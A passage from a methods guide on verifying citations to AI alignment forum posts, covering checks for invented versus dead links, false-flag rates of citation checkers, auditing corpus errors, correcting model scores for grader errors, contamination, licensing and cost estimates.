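Two hypothetical citations show how the steps lead to a verdict. In the first, a model cites a real but obscure post, Issa Rice's 2018 "GraphQL tutorial for LessWrong and Effective Altruism Forum", with the right title, author and year but one wrong character in the identifier. The second citation is for an invented post, "Reward Models That Doubt Themselves", attributed to Lena Hartwick on the Alignment Forum in March 2021.

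| Step | Rice's tutorial | The Hartwick post |
|---|---|---|
| Address | No post at the link | No post at the link |
| Identifier | Unknown to the forum | Unknown to the forum |
| Title and author | The title search finds the post, under the account "riceissa" | No such title or account, and nothing similar from February to April 2021 |
| Mirrors, archives, web | Not needed | Nothing |
| Independent citations | Not needed | None |
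| Verdict | Found with wrong details (the link) | Not found after a complete search |

After two steps, the citations look equally bad, so a checker that tested only links and identifiers would call both invented.

The verdict on the Hartwick post relies heavily on the dataset that Kirchner and colleagues collected in June 2022. A real post from March 2021 would be missing from both that dataset and today's forum only if it disappeared within about 15 months or their program failed to save it. Both are possible, so the verdict should include a date and change if somebody produces a copy. If the citation had named Hartwick's personal blog instead of the Alignment Forum, the verdict from the same empty searches would be "cannot be decided".

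### Dead addresses and invented ones

A link that fails may have worked once, or a model may have made it up. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* used the Wayback Machine to tell these cases apart. The researchers requested every address the models cited. If a server returned an error or didn't respond, they checked whether the archive had ever saved the page. They called the address "stale" if it had a capture and "hallucinated" if it had none. They didn't count the error code 403 as a failure, because it often means a site is blocking automated requests.

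The failed addresses were mostly dead pages for some systems and mostly invented ones for others. OpenAI's deep research agent, which runs many searches before writing a long report, had a failure rate of 10.1%, but about two thirds of its failed addresses had archived captures, so it had probably retrieved real pages from an outdated index. For four of OpenAI's simpler search models, none of the failed addresses had captures, so by this test the models had invented them all. Each model had only about 18 to 35 failures, though, so the absence of dead pages could easily be due to chance.

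The method's main weakness is that it counts a real page as invented if the Wayback Machine never saved it. The researchers acknowledge this in a footnote but still describe their hallucination rates as lower bounds, even though this error would make the rates too high. The problem could be large. When the Internet Archive checked Pew's addresses, it found no capture for nearly four in ten of the dead ones. The method would label all of these as hallucinated, though most had presumably worked once. Pages that people cite may be better archived than this sample, but obscure forum posts may not be.

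Sites that block automated requests are also hard to check. Reddit limits these requests so strictly that the researchers checked some of its addresses by hand and then counted all of them as live. Reddit supplied 18.2% of GPT-5.1's citations, so counting them all as failures would have raised GPT-5.1's failure rate from 8.5% to 26.7%.

The researchers also released urlhealth, a program that sorts web addresses into live, dead, likely hallucinated and unknown. They opened 600 of the unknown addresses in a real browser, and 89% were live or blocked only to programs. When they let three models use urlhealth to check their own answers, the share of broken links fell below 1%. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, ran the same checks but kept proposing addresses that the program had already flagged.

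On the alignment forums, a checker can search the archive for a post's identifier under any slug and on every host. If the search finds nothing, the post may still exist, because the search tests only the address. Rice's tutorial, for example, is real, although its citation gives an address that never existed.

### Deleted posts

A deleted post did exist, so the verdict is "found" if a reliable trace survives. The best places to look are collections made before the deletion, such as the 2022 dataset, StampyAI's rows and the third-party copy of the EA Forum. The builder can also search saved posts and comments for the missing identifier. If another author used it in a link years ago, the post almost certainly existed, because nobody would type that string by chance. The words around the link often give the title or author too.

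The forum's response may also help show whether a missing post ever existed, because some sites respond differently to requests for deleted posts than to requests for posts that never existed. The builder can test this by requesting a post known to be deleted and then one with an invented identifier. If the two responses differ, the builder can compare the response for the cited identifier with both.

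Some posts, like many of the deleted tweets in Pew's study, disappear within days, before anyone copies them. A person may have read such a post while it was online and cited it honestly. A model usually learns about a post from a page or a dataset, so finding no trace of the post is stronger evidence against a model's citation than against a person's.

If the corpus maintainers have removed a whole record at the author's request, the check should return "cannot be decided", as it does for private drafts.

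### Pages that repeat an invented reference

A search can also wrongly indicate that a paper exists. *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* (Tay, 2025) describes a nonexistent paper with 43 citations in Google Scholar. When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find it, ChatGPT confidently replied that the paper existed and pointed to a page from another journal, but that page only cited the paper. The paid version sometimes recognised the reference as fake, but its answer varied with the prompt.

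Google Scholar makes people more likely to cite papers that don't exist. It extracts the references from each paper it indexes and looks for matching documents. If it finds no match, it may still create an entry, marked "[CITATION]", with no abstract and usually no link. Other people then find the entry, assume the paper exists and cite it, which raises its citation count. Library catalogues and reference managers can also copy the entry.

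People, as well as language models, can create false references. Tay's example may have begun as a human copying error, since some of the papers that cite it are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT. However, Tay doubts even those dates because the papers are of such poor quality.

The nonexistent conference paper that *HalluCitation Matters* found in Google Scholar was supposedly about an AI safety topic, jailbreaking language models (getting around their safety training), and other papers now cite it. The study also found faulty entries for a real OpenAI report, "Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning". Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar both left out its first author, Alex Ray, and a wrong arXiv number for it has spread to hundreds of citations. OpenAI published the report on its website, with no journal record to correct the error.

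Repeated citation is therefore weak evidence that a work exists. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* accepted a reference as real if Google Scholar had a clear record or showed several papers consistently citing the same title. This cautious rule was meant to avoid overstating the number of hallucinations. But the study also found a growing number of entries that exist only as citations, and its rule would accept any that enough papers repeat, so an existence check needs stricter evidence.

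However, a citation-only entry can refer to a real post. Tay's own Medium posts have such entries because scholarly papers cite them, and a forum post can get one the same way. The entry is useful because it lists the citing papers for the checker to open.

A citing page counts as independent evidence if it contains something that its writer could hardly have got from a bibliography, for example:

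- a quotation, or a summary that goes well beyond the title;
- a reply from the post's author;
- a comment that responds to a particular passage.

Ten bibliographies with the same wording may all go back to one mistake, as with the wrong title for AugMix.

Agreement between models calls for similar caution. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* found that when at least three models cited the same work, it was real 95.6% of the time. Agreement can therefore help decide which citations to check first, but models learn from many of the same pages, so three of them may repeat one widely copied error.

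### Why scholarly checkers fail on forum posts

Existing studies of fabricated citations mostly concern journal and conference papers, and their methods reflect this. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* searched Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex for 111 million references, then used GPT-4o-mini to identify and remove references that were unlikely to be academic. This step alone cut the unmatched share from 4.9% to 2.33%. It made sense for a study of academic references, but it would remove most forum posts.

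Xu and colleagues come closest to a figure for forum posts. Their program examined 2.2 million citations in 56,381 papers on machine learning and computer security, and flagged 2,530. Sixteen research assistants then spent about a month checking the flags by hand:

| What the flagged citation was | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A real work | 1,301 | 51.4% |
| A website, blog or repository | 490 | 19.4% |
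| Untraceable | 603 | 23.8% |
| A real work with seriously wrong details | 136 | 5.4% |

Almost a fifth of the flags were for websites, blogs and repositories, even though the program searched the open web as well as scholarly databases. Xu and colleagues don't count forum posts separately or report how many non-academic sources passed, so nobody can calculate a false-flag rate for forums from these numbers.

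*HalluCitation Matters* used the number of flagged references in a paper as a sign of fabrication. Of the papers with one flag, 5.45% contained a fabricated reference, compared with 77% of those with four or more. The pattern holds because parsing errors rarely affect several references in a row. It would not hold for an alignment paper that cites ten LessWrong posts, since a scholarly index would probably miss all ten for the same reason.

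Almost all the real references in *HALLMARK* came from machine learning conferences. The false-flag rate, the share of real references that a checker wrongly calls fabricated, ranged from 0.043 to 0.702.

| Checker | Fabricated references detected | False-flag rate |
|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup only | 0.218 | 0.043 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.906 | 0.154 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.837 | 0.411 |
| GPT-5.1 with database lookups | 0.967 | 0.478 |
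| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.911 | 0.702 |

The DOI lookup wrongly flagged few real references, but it missed almost four fifths of the fabricated ones. Giving GPT-5.1 access to Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv helped it catch more fabrications, but it wrongly flagged nearly half of the real references. It tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match, even though each database lacks many real papers.

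These conditions were favourable because *HALLMARK* had accepted a real reference only if its title appeared in at least two databases. A typical forum post appears in none. The researchers recommend flagging a reference only when several databases lack it or when its details conflict, and having a person check the other doubtful cases. That is good advice for papers, because different databases lack different papers. But scholarly databases share the same gap for forum posts, so agreement among three of them adds very little evidence that a post doesn't exist.

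Without lookups, GPT-5.1's false-flag rate rose from 41% to 76% on papers from 2024 and 2025, apparently because it treated unfamiliar references as fake. Two Claude models' rates stayed about the same on the newer papers, but these models may have seen the same DBLP records in training.

*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) compared five tools on 104 references from three scholarly documents. A manual check had found that 71 were real and 33 had problems, including wrong details as well as fabrication.

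| Tool | Problems caught, of 33 | Real references flagged, of 71 |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

Even the most conservative tool flagged 28% of the real references and missed almost half of the problems. Three documents are too few to rank the tools, and some errors came from extracting references badly from PDFs. Still, the error rates are far too high to treat a flag as proof of a problem.

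*CiteAudit* shows how much a tool's false-flag rate can depend on the references used to test it. GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged none of 3,586 clean references from bibliographic databases, but 1,379 of 2,889 (48%) taken from real manuscripts and other scholarly sources. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate fell from 94% on the clean set to 26% on the real-world set. The researchers describe the two sets as strongly consistent, but their statistical test covered only how often one tool, GPTZero, caught fake references. GPTZero's false-flag rate rose from 17% on the clean set to 47% on the real-world set. The researchers' own system had rates of 4% and 5%.

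The answer keys contain errors too. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser had GPT-4.1-mini search the web for 75 citations that his program had labelled fabricated. The model classified eight as real. No person checked these classifications, so the true number could be higher or lower.

None of these studies measured a false-flag rate on alignment forum posts. The rate would very probably be higher there for any tool that relies on scholarly databases.

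### What a flag is worth

Even a good checker can be wrong most of the time when it flags a citation. If *p* is the share of citations that are fabricated, *d* the share of fabrications that the checker detects, and *f* its false-flag rate, then the share of flags that are right is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The table uses Claude Opus 4.7's results from *HALLMARK*, with *d* = 0.906 and *f* = 0.154, for 1,000 citations.

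| Share fabricated | Fabricated and flagged | Real and flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 453 | 77 | 85% |
| 20% | 181 | 123 | 60% |
| 2% | 18 | 151 | 11% |
| 0.4% | 4 | 153 | 2% |

All four shares are realistic for some kind of text. Xu and colleagues asked 13 models for lists of computer science references, and about half of the references were invalid, ranging from 14% to 95% by model. *HALLMARK* uses 2% as a realistic figure for conference submissions. For arXiv papers, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* estimated 0.39% in August 2025. A checker that is useful for screening a model's answers could therefore be nearly useless for screening published papers.

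RefChecker and CheckIfExist wrongly flagged close to half of the genuine references in tests on ordinary citations. If a checker did the same with forum posts, only 31% of its flags would be correct when 20% of citations are fabricated, and 4% when 2% are.

The rates can also change over time. On the same test entries, Opus 4.7's false-flag rate was 0.072 in May 2026 and 0.154 in September. Rewording the prompt changed models' rates by 10 to 37 percentage points. Anyone who reports such a rate should therefore give the date and the prompt.

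If 2% of citations are fabricated and a checker detects 90.6% of them, it can wrongly flag only about one real citation in 500 for nine in ten of its flags to be right. GPT-5.2 met this standard on *CiteAudit*'s clean set, where it caught 91% of the fakes without a false flag, but fell far short on the real-world set. The best combination in *HALLMARK*, a rule-based program that sent doubtful cases to a language model, detected 99.0% of fabricated citations and wrongly flagged 3.7% of real ones. If 2% of citations were fabricated, about 35% of its flags would be right. This estimate is probably optimistic, because the same researchers developed the rule-based program alongside the test.

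An automatic flag is better used to choose which citations get the full existence check. In the 2% example, Opus 4.7 flags 169 of the 1,000 citations. If the full check finds 98% of the real works among them, about 18 fabricated citations and three real ones remain without a match, so about 86% of the citations marked "not found" are fabricated. The true figure would be somewhat lower, because the obscure posts that a model wrongly flags are also the ones a search is most likely to miss.

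## Measuring errors in the corpus and their effect on model scores

*HALLMARK*, a test for citation checkers, once had 27 real papers labelled as fabrications in the part of the data behind its main results. Its builders found the errors when they looked up the entries again in live databases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had flagged 19 of these papers as fabricated, and Claude Opus 4.7 had flagged eight. Those flags would have counted as correct under the old labels but are false positives under the corrected ones.

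With the old labels, Sonnet's false-flag rate would have been about 13.0% and Opus's 14.6%, according to a rough calculation from the published figures. With the corrected labels, the rates are 16.1% and 15.4%, so fixing 27 of the 1,119 labels changed which model had the lower rate. The builder of a verified corpus should look for label errors before anyone uses it to score a model.

### Drawing and checking a sample

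An audit starts from a fixed release of the corpus, so that nobody edits a record during the check. The builder samples the verified records, stratified by source type (forum posts, blogs, preprints, organisations' reports and shared documents). Two people who did not make the records then check every field independently. They should look up each value at the source before they see the recorded one, because people who see an answer first tend to confirm it. They mark each field "correct", "wrong" or "can't tell". A third person settles disagreements, and the log keeps both original marks.

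The auditors need written rules for each field. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), annotators examined tests of language models in Icelandic, sometimes using a 10% sample. In three cases their agreement was only "questionable", and they may have drawn the line between "flawed" and "severely flawed" in different places. Some also knew that a test was machine-translated, which may have made them harsher. Corpus auditors could be just as suspicious of records from an old mirror, so the builder should hide each record's source from them if possible.

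Two indexes can give different publication years for the same article without either being wrong. Mongeon, Hare and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Document Type, Language, Publication Year, and Author Count Discrepancies*, compared articles and reviews that appear in both OpenAlex and Web of Science, a commercial index. The publication year differed for 8.1% of them. When they checked a random sample of 394 differences by hand, few were errors. Usually one index had the year the article first appeared online, and the other had the year of the journal issue. Without a rule accepting both dates, two careful auditors would disagree about many of these records.

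### Agreement between the auditors

Cohen's kappa measures how much two people agree beyond what chance would produce. If *p<sub>o</sub>* is the share of cases where they agree and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the share expected by chance, then

κ = (*p<sub>o</sub>* − *p<sub>e</sub>*) / (1 − *p<sub>e</sub>*)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose auditors A and B check the publication dates of 300 records:

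| | B marks "correct" | B marks "wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| A marks "correct" | 270 | 10 |
| A marks "wrong" | 8 | 12 |

A and B agree on 282 records, or 94%. But A marks 93.3% of the dates correct and B marks 92.7%, so they would agree by chance on 0.933 × 0.927 + 0.067 × 0.073, or about 87%. Kappa is therefore (0.94 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87), or about 0.54, which is only moderate agreement.

Kappa can be misleading when errors are very rare. If two auditors each mark one of the same 300 dates as wrong but pick different ones, they agree 99.3% of the time, yet kappa is slightly below zero. The builder should therefore publish the four counts alongside kappa. In *Detecting Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Model Outputs*, Misra and Udandarao (2026) had two annotators label about 200 citations and settle their disagreements. The paper mentions reporting kappa but gives neither its value nor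 the counts, so readers can't judge how hard the labelling was.

The counts also help estimate how many errors both auditors missed. Suppose the third person confirms 24 errors, or 8% of the dates: 12 that both marked, six that only A marked and six that only B marked. Each auditor found 12 of the other's 18, or two thirds. If they work independently, together they miss one ninth of all errors, which suggests about three more and a true rate of 9%. The true rate is probably higher still, because an error that is hard for one person to spot is usually hard for another.

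### Error rates and intervals

An audit should report a separate error rate for each field, because a grader may ignore some fields and rely heavily on others. Here are invented results for 300 records drawn at random from a whole corpus:

| Field | Errors | Error rate | 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 0 | 0% | Below 1.0% |
| Authors | 9 | 3.0% | 1.6 to 5.6% |
| Publication date | 24 | 8.0% | 5.4 to 11.6% |

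An audit that finds no errors only puts an upper limit on the error rate. If a share *e* of the titles is wrong, the chance that 300 random records contain no wrong title is (1 − *e*)<sup>300</sup>. This falls to 5% when *e* is 0.99%, so finding no wrong titles in 300 records supports an error rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. For other sample sizes, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of records.

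Finding no errors in a sample of 300 records shows that the error rate is below about 1%, but only for the group the builder sampled. If 60 of those records are blog posts, the sample shows only that the rate for blog posts is below about 5%. The 1% limit also assumes that the auditors notice every error. If they miss one in nine, the limit rises to about 1.1%. When one source type makes up a larger share of the sample than of the corpus, the builder has to weight each type's error rate by its share of the corpus.

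### Looking where errors are likely

If most records are right, checking a random sample mostly means checking correct records, so auditors often look at suspicious items first. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a statistical method to estimate each question's difficulty and each model's ability from the pattern of answers. A wrong label can stand out because able models repeatedly give a different answer. Of the items the method flagged, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others.

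Even a method this good can miss many errors. If it flagged 500 of 10,000 records, then at these rates about 405 of the flagged records would have problems, but so would 285 of the other 9,500. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) tested other automatic signals on 373 multiple-choice questions, nine of which experts had marked as flawed. The signals found only two to four of the nine.

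A corpus builder should check all the suspicious records and a random sample of the rest. A record might be suspicious if its copies have different bylines, or if several models give the same answer and it differs from the one in the record. The builder can then estimate the number of errors in each group and add the two estimates.

Comparing two databases is another quick way to find suspicious records, but it misses any error that both contain, as Mongeon and colleagues point out. This is a serious weakness for forum posts, since a mirror usually copies its data from the forum, including any incomplete bylines.

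Recent audits of answer keys have found widely varying error rates. *Jais 3* (2026), the report on an Arabic-centred language model, describes an audit of 15 sets of test questions. The audit removed 3,634 of 69,168 items (5.3%), and the rate ranged from 0.6% to 18.2% across the sets. Arabic speakers reviewed a random sample of the removed items. Such a review can reveal good items removed by mistake but not bad items that were kept, so a corpus audit should sample both removed and kept items.

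In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test for language models. They accepted 668 unchanged and corrected 1,143, using repairs that two independent teams of experts proposed. They kept the other 689 as "uncertain" and noted what kind of expert could settle each one. A corpus could use similar notes for its disputed records, such as "needs the author's confirmation" or "needs an older capture".

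On the revised test, eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), excluding flawed questions and fixing the grading raised average scores by 46 points on three tests drawn from public sources. The auditors attributed 148 of the 152 cases they examined to errors in the test or its grader, and the other four to errors by the model.

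Readers should treat such increases with some caution. An audit of rejected answers alone can only raise a score, because it misses wrong answers that the grader accepted. Corpus auditors should examine accepted citations too.

### How errors change a model's score

Suppose a model gets a share *p* of its citations right. Because of errors in the corpus, the grader rejects a share *f* of the correct citations and accepts a share *g* of the wrong ones. The observed score is then

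*s* = *p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*g*

If *p* = 0.80, *f* = 0.10 and *g* = 0.02, the observed score is 0.72 + 0.004, or 0.724. The model loses almost eight points through no fault of its own. Solving for *p* gives the correction:

*p* = (*s* − *g*) / (1 − *f* − *g*)

Here the formula gives (0.724 − 0.02) / 0.88 = 0.80. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers.

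Errors can also make a weak model look better than it is. The observed score is too high when *p* is below *g*/(*f* + *g*), which is 0.17 in this example, and too low when *p* is above it. Errors also shrink the differences between models, so a true gap of ten points appears as 8.8.

The builder measures *f* and *g* by sampling citations from models' answers, having people check each one fully without using the corpus, and comparing their verdicts with the grader's. The audit of the records doesn't give these rates directly, because wrong dates in 8% of records cause few wrong rejections if the grader allows several dates, while an overlooked cross-post can cause one even if every other field is right.

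Because *f* and *g* are estimates, they add uncertainty to the corrected score. If the model made *n* citations, and people checked *m*<sub>1</sub> correct and *m*<sub>0</sub> wrong ones, the standard error is approximately

√[*s*(1 − *s*)/*n* + *p*<sup>2</sup>*f*(1 − *f*)/*m*<sub>1</sub> + (1 − *p*)<sup>2</sup>*g*(1 − *g*)/*m*<sub>0</sub>] / (1 − *f* − *g*)

With 1,000 citations from the model and 200 checked citations of each kind, the corrected score is 80%, give or take 4.9 points. The uncorrected score has a narrower margin of 2.8 points, but its interval of about 70 to 75% excludes the true value.

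Most of the extra uncertainty comes from *f*. Lee and colleagues recommend checking a few answers of each kind first, then dividing the remaining checks to narrow the interval as much as possible. In this example, checking 350 correct citations and 50 wrong ones would reduce the margin to 4.3 points with the same total work. Their full method also adjusts for small samples, which matters when people find almost no errors of one kind.

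### When the correction fails

The formula assumes that the error rates *f* and *g* are the same for the citations people checked and the citations in the test, although the share of correct citations can differ between the two, as Lee and colleagues show. Corpora could easily break this assumption, because obscure posts are more likely than famous ones to have missing copies or incomplete bylines.

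Suppose the grader wrongly rejects 2% of correct citations to famous posts and 30% of those to obscure posts. Two models each get 80% of their citations right. Famous posts make up 90% of model A's correct citations but only half of model B's.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True score | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Observed score | 76.6% | 67.6% |
| Corrected with *f* = 0.10 for both | 84.7% | 74.5% |
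| Corrected with each model's own *f* | 80.0% | 80.0% |

Using one value of *f* for both models increases the false gap from nine points to just over ten, because the correction divides every difference by 1 − *f* − *g*, including differences caused by the grader's errors.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a much worse case with real data. On biology questions from a multi-subject test, Google's Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the grader, the uncorrected scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A correction with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. Separate error rates avoided this false certainty, but the interval ran from about −64 to +53 points, too wide to show which model was more accurate.

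The grader in that test could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. For Gemma, 1 − *f* − *g* was only 0.09, compared with 0.88 in the citation example. A reasonable corpus should therefore cause much smaller distortions. Fiedler recommends reporting this quantity for each model, along with the difference between models and its interval. A difference close to zero is reassuring but doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference included zero, yet the shared correction still produced a clear gap between two models that were almost equally accurate.

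The correction can also produce a negative share of correct citations, for example when *g* is 2% and a model's observed score is 1%, and the builder can then only report zero. It corrects only the total, so it doesn't show which verdicts were wrong. Whenever the builder has time, it is better to fix the records and use the formula only for the errors that remain.

### Coverage and undecided citations

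A score also depends on how citations that the grader can't decide are counted. Suppose a model gives 1,000 citations, and the grader accepts 640, rejects 160 and leaves 200 undecided. Coverage is 80%, because the grader decided 800 of the 1,000, and accuracy among those 800 is also 80%. Accuracy across all 1,000 would be 64% if every undecided citation were wrong and 84% if every one were right. A report should give the accuracy among decided citations, the coverage and both limits.

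In one part of *HALLMARK*'s data, DeepSeek-R1 had no verdict on 21.7% of entries because of failed requests. Its detection rate was 81% without those entries and 64% when they counted as "valid". Fourteen of the 42 released result files recorded full coverage even though they listed undecided entries, so it is safer to calculate coverage from the individual verdicts.

Each undecided citation needs a reason, such as "private draft", "failed search" or "no saved text", because a failed search may succeed next week but a private draft should stay undecided. Reports should give coverage separately for famous and obscure posts, since a grader with 95% coverage overall might decide only half of the obscure ones. They should also give separate figures for existence, description, address and support.

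### Releases and corrections

Every reported score should include the number of the corpus release used to compute it. *HALLMARK* uses one version number for the structure of its entries and another for their content. A tag in its public code repository fixes the files in each release, and a separate log lists every label that the audit changed. But only three of its 42 result files contain a hash of the scored data, so nobody can confirm from the files alone which version was used for the others. A corpus builder can avoid this problem by having the grader write the release number and hash into every result.

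A change log should show old and new values with the evidence. The release numbers here are invented, but the errors are real ones from published reference lists:

| Release | Record | Old value | New value | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Cotra's draft report on AI timelines | 2022 | 2020 | A page from 1 October 2020 that links to the post |
| 1.2 | Kirchner and colleagues' paper | arXiv:2022.4338861 | arXiv:2206.02841, with the old number kept as a known error | arXiv listing and PDF |

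Anyone should be able to report a mistake in the corpus. Riedel and Deibel warned users of their database that classifying more than 1,500 papers would produce errors, and invited corrections by email or in a shared document. They also released a fixed snapshot alongside a library they could keep editing. This is a good arrangement, though readers had to write to them for an up-to-date copy.

The builder should ask for evidence with each correction and log both accepted and rejected requests. Reports from users are predictably biased, because a company whose model loses points has a good reason to report a wrong rejection but little reason to report a wrong acceptance. After accepting corrections that affect scores, the builder should rerun the grader on every model's saved answers. Otherwise, someone comparing an old score with a new one could mistake a change in the corpus for progress.

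Dated re-checks for edits and dead links continue between releases, and a person reviews disputed records again once a year. Each major release also needs a new random audit sample. Once the builder has fixed the errors in the old sample, it has fewer errors than the rest of the corpus and can no longer be used to estimate the corpus's error rate.

### Publishing a corpus without spoiling the test

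Publishing the records lets authors and other researchers find mistakes, but AI companies may then train models on the records. A model could learn the answers and do well on the test without getting better at citing other posts.

This problem is slightly different for a citation corpus than for an exam. A public post's author and date aren't secret, and a model that has learned them from the forums deserves credit. The list of works in the test does need protection, along with any false citations the builder made up. If a company knows which 500 posts will appear, it can train on those and ignore the others.

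*HALLMARK* publishes most of its entries but keeps 454 private. It also includes unique codes called canary strings. A model that repeats one has almost certainly trained on the file. None of the tested models repeated a code in the released records, but this is weak evidence that they hadn't trained on the data, because a company can filter out the codes and keep the entries.

The private part isn't fully separate from the public data either, because 109 of its 244 fabricated entries are altered versions of papers that appear there as genuine. A model that has memorised the public entries might recognise the alterations. A corpus builder should therefore keep each work and all its copies and altered citations together, in either the public or the private part.

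Errors in the answer key can reveal contamination too. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* found a reward model (a model that scores answers during training) that agreed with 78% of the detected wrong labels, while similar models agreed with 38%. This suggests the model had trained on the test or something close to it. The builder of a citation corpus can look for the same pattern after correcting a record. If a model repeats a mistake that appeared only in an early release, it probably learned the mistake from that release.

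A reasonable compromise has four parts:

- Publish a random sample of the records in full, and keep another random sample for testing.
- Let an outside auditor check the private records and publish the error rate.
- Publish a hash of the private file with a long random string added, so that the builder can later prove that nobody changed it.
- Replace the private sample every year and publish the old one.

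Models with web access make it harder to keep the test secret, because running it sends the questions to the model's provider. New private samples and posts published after a model's training ended both help. A large gap between a model's public and private scores is a warning sign. With 500 citations in each set, a seven-point gap has a margin of error of about five points, so smaller gaps may easily be due to chance.

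### Licences for text and records

Permission to publish a text depends on where and when the author posted it. The EA Forum has required new content, including comments, to carry a Creative Commons Attribution licence (CC BY 4.0) since 1 December 2022. Effective Ventures' *Terms of Use*, which cover the forum, let other users reproduce and share this content in whole or in part for any purpose. CC BY requires credit, a link to the licence and a note of any changes, including the removal of comments or formatting. Older posts have a licence only if their authors added one.

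| Source | May the builder publish the full text? |
|---|---|
| EA Forum post since December 2022 | Yes, with credit |
| Older EA Forum post | Only with a licence notice or the author's permission |
| LessWrong post without a licence notice | Best to ask the author |
| arXiv paper | Depends on the licence shown on its listing |

If an author posted an essay on both LessWrong and the EA Forum in 2024, the builder can use the EA Forum copy under CC BY. The license isn't valid if somebody else copied the essay there without permission, since only the copyright holder can license it.

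arXiv lets authors choose from several licences. Many choose the basic one, which lets arXiv distribute the paper but gives no such right to anyone else. Its terms for programs tell users not to offer papers from their own servers unless the licence or the copyright holder allows it. Titles, authors, abstracts and other descriptive data are free to reuse, so a corpus can include the full record of a paper whose text it can't publish.

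Records from earlier collections may have their own licence conditions. Riedel and Deibel's database, for example, has a share-alike licence, while *HALLMARK* uses the MIT licence, which has no such condition. A builder who wants terms like *HALLMARK*'s should keep material copied from Riedel and Deibel in a separate file, or collect the facts again from the original sources.

Releasing only records and hashes avoids most of these problems. Users fetch the texts themselves, clean them with the corpus's program and compare the hashes to confirm they have the right version. But users can't check support against a post that has disappeared, so their coverage will fall over time. A builder could reduce this loss by including the full text wherever a licence allows it and only a hash elsewhere.

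### What a corpus costs

*CiteAudit* calls checking citations by hand "highly labor-intensive" but doesn't report how long each one took. In Xu and colleagues' study, 16 assistants checked 2,530 citations by hand in a month, or about an hour per citation if they each worked full time (160 hours). That estimate is probably too high for an ordinary record, because the study's program had already passed the easy citations and the assistants may have worked part time.

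The table gives the estimated labour for verifying 1,000 records, assuming that 80% take 15 minutes each and the rest, which have missing pages or unclear authors, take an hour each.

| Task | Calculation | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Verifying the records | 800 × 15 minutes + 200 × 60 minutes | 400 |
| Auditing 300 of them | 300 × 2 people × 10 minutes | 100 |
| Settling disagreements | 45 records × 15 minutes | 11 |
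| One year of re-checks | 1,000 × 2 minutes | 33 |
| Total | | 544 |

This is about 33 minutes per record, or $16 at $30 an hour. The estimate leaves out writing the software and corresponding with authors. Its times are guesses, so a builder should time the first 50 records and recalculate. The estimate depends most on the share of difficult records. If that share were 40% instead of 20%, verification alone would take 550 hours.

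At the same average of 24 minutes each, checking all 14,271 rows of StampyAI's dataset would take one person about 5,700 hours, or three and a half years of full-time work. A small group could more realistically verify a random sample of 1,000 works.
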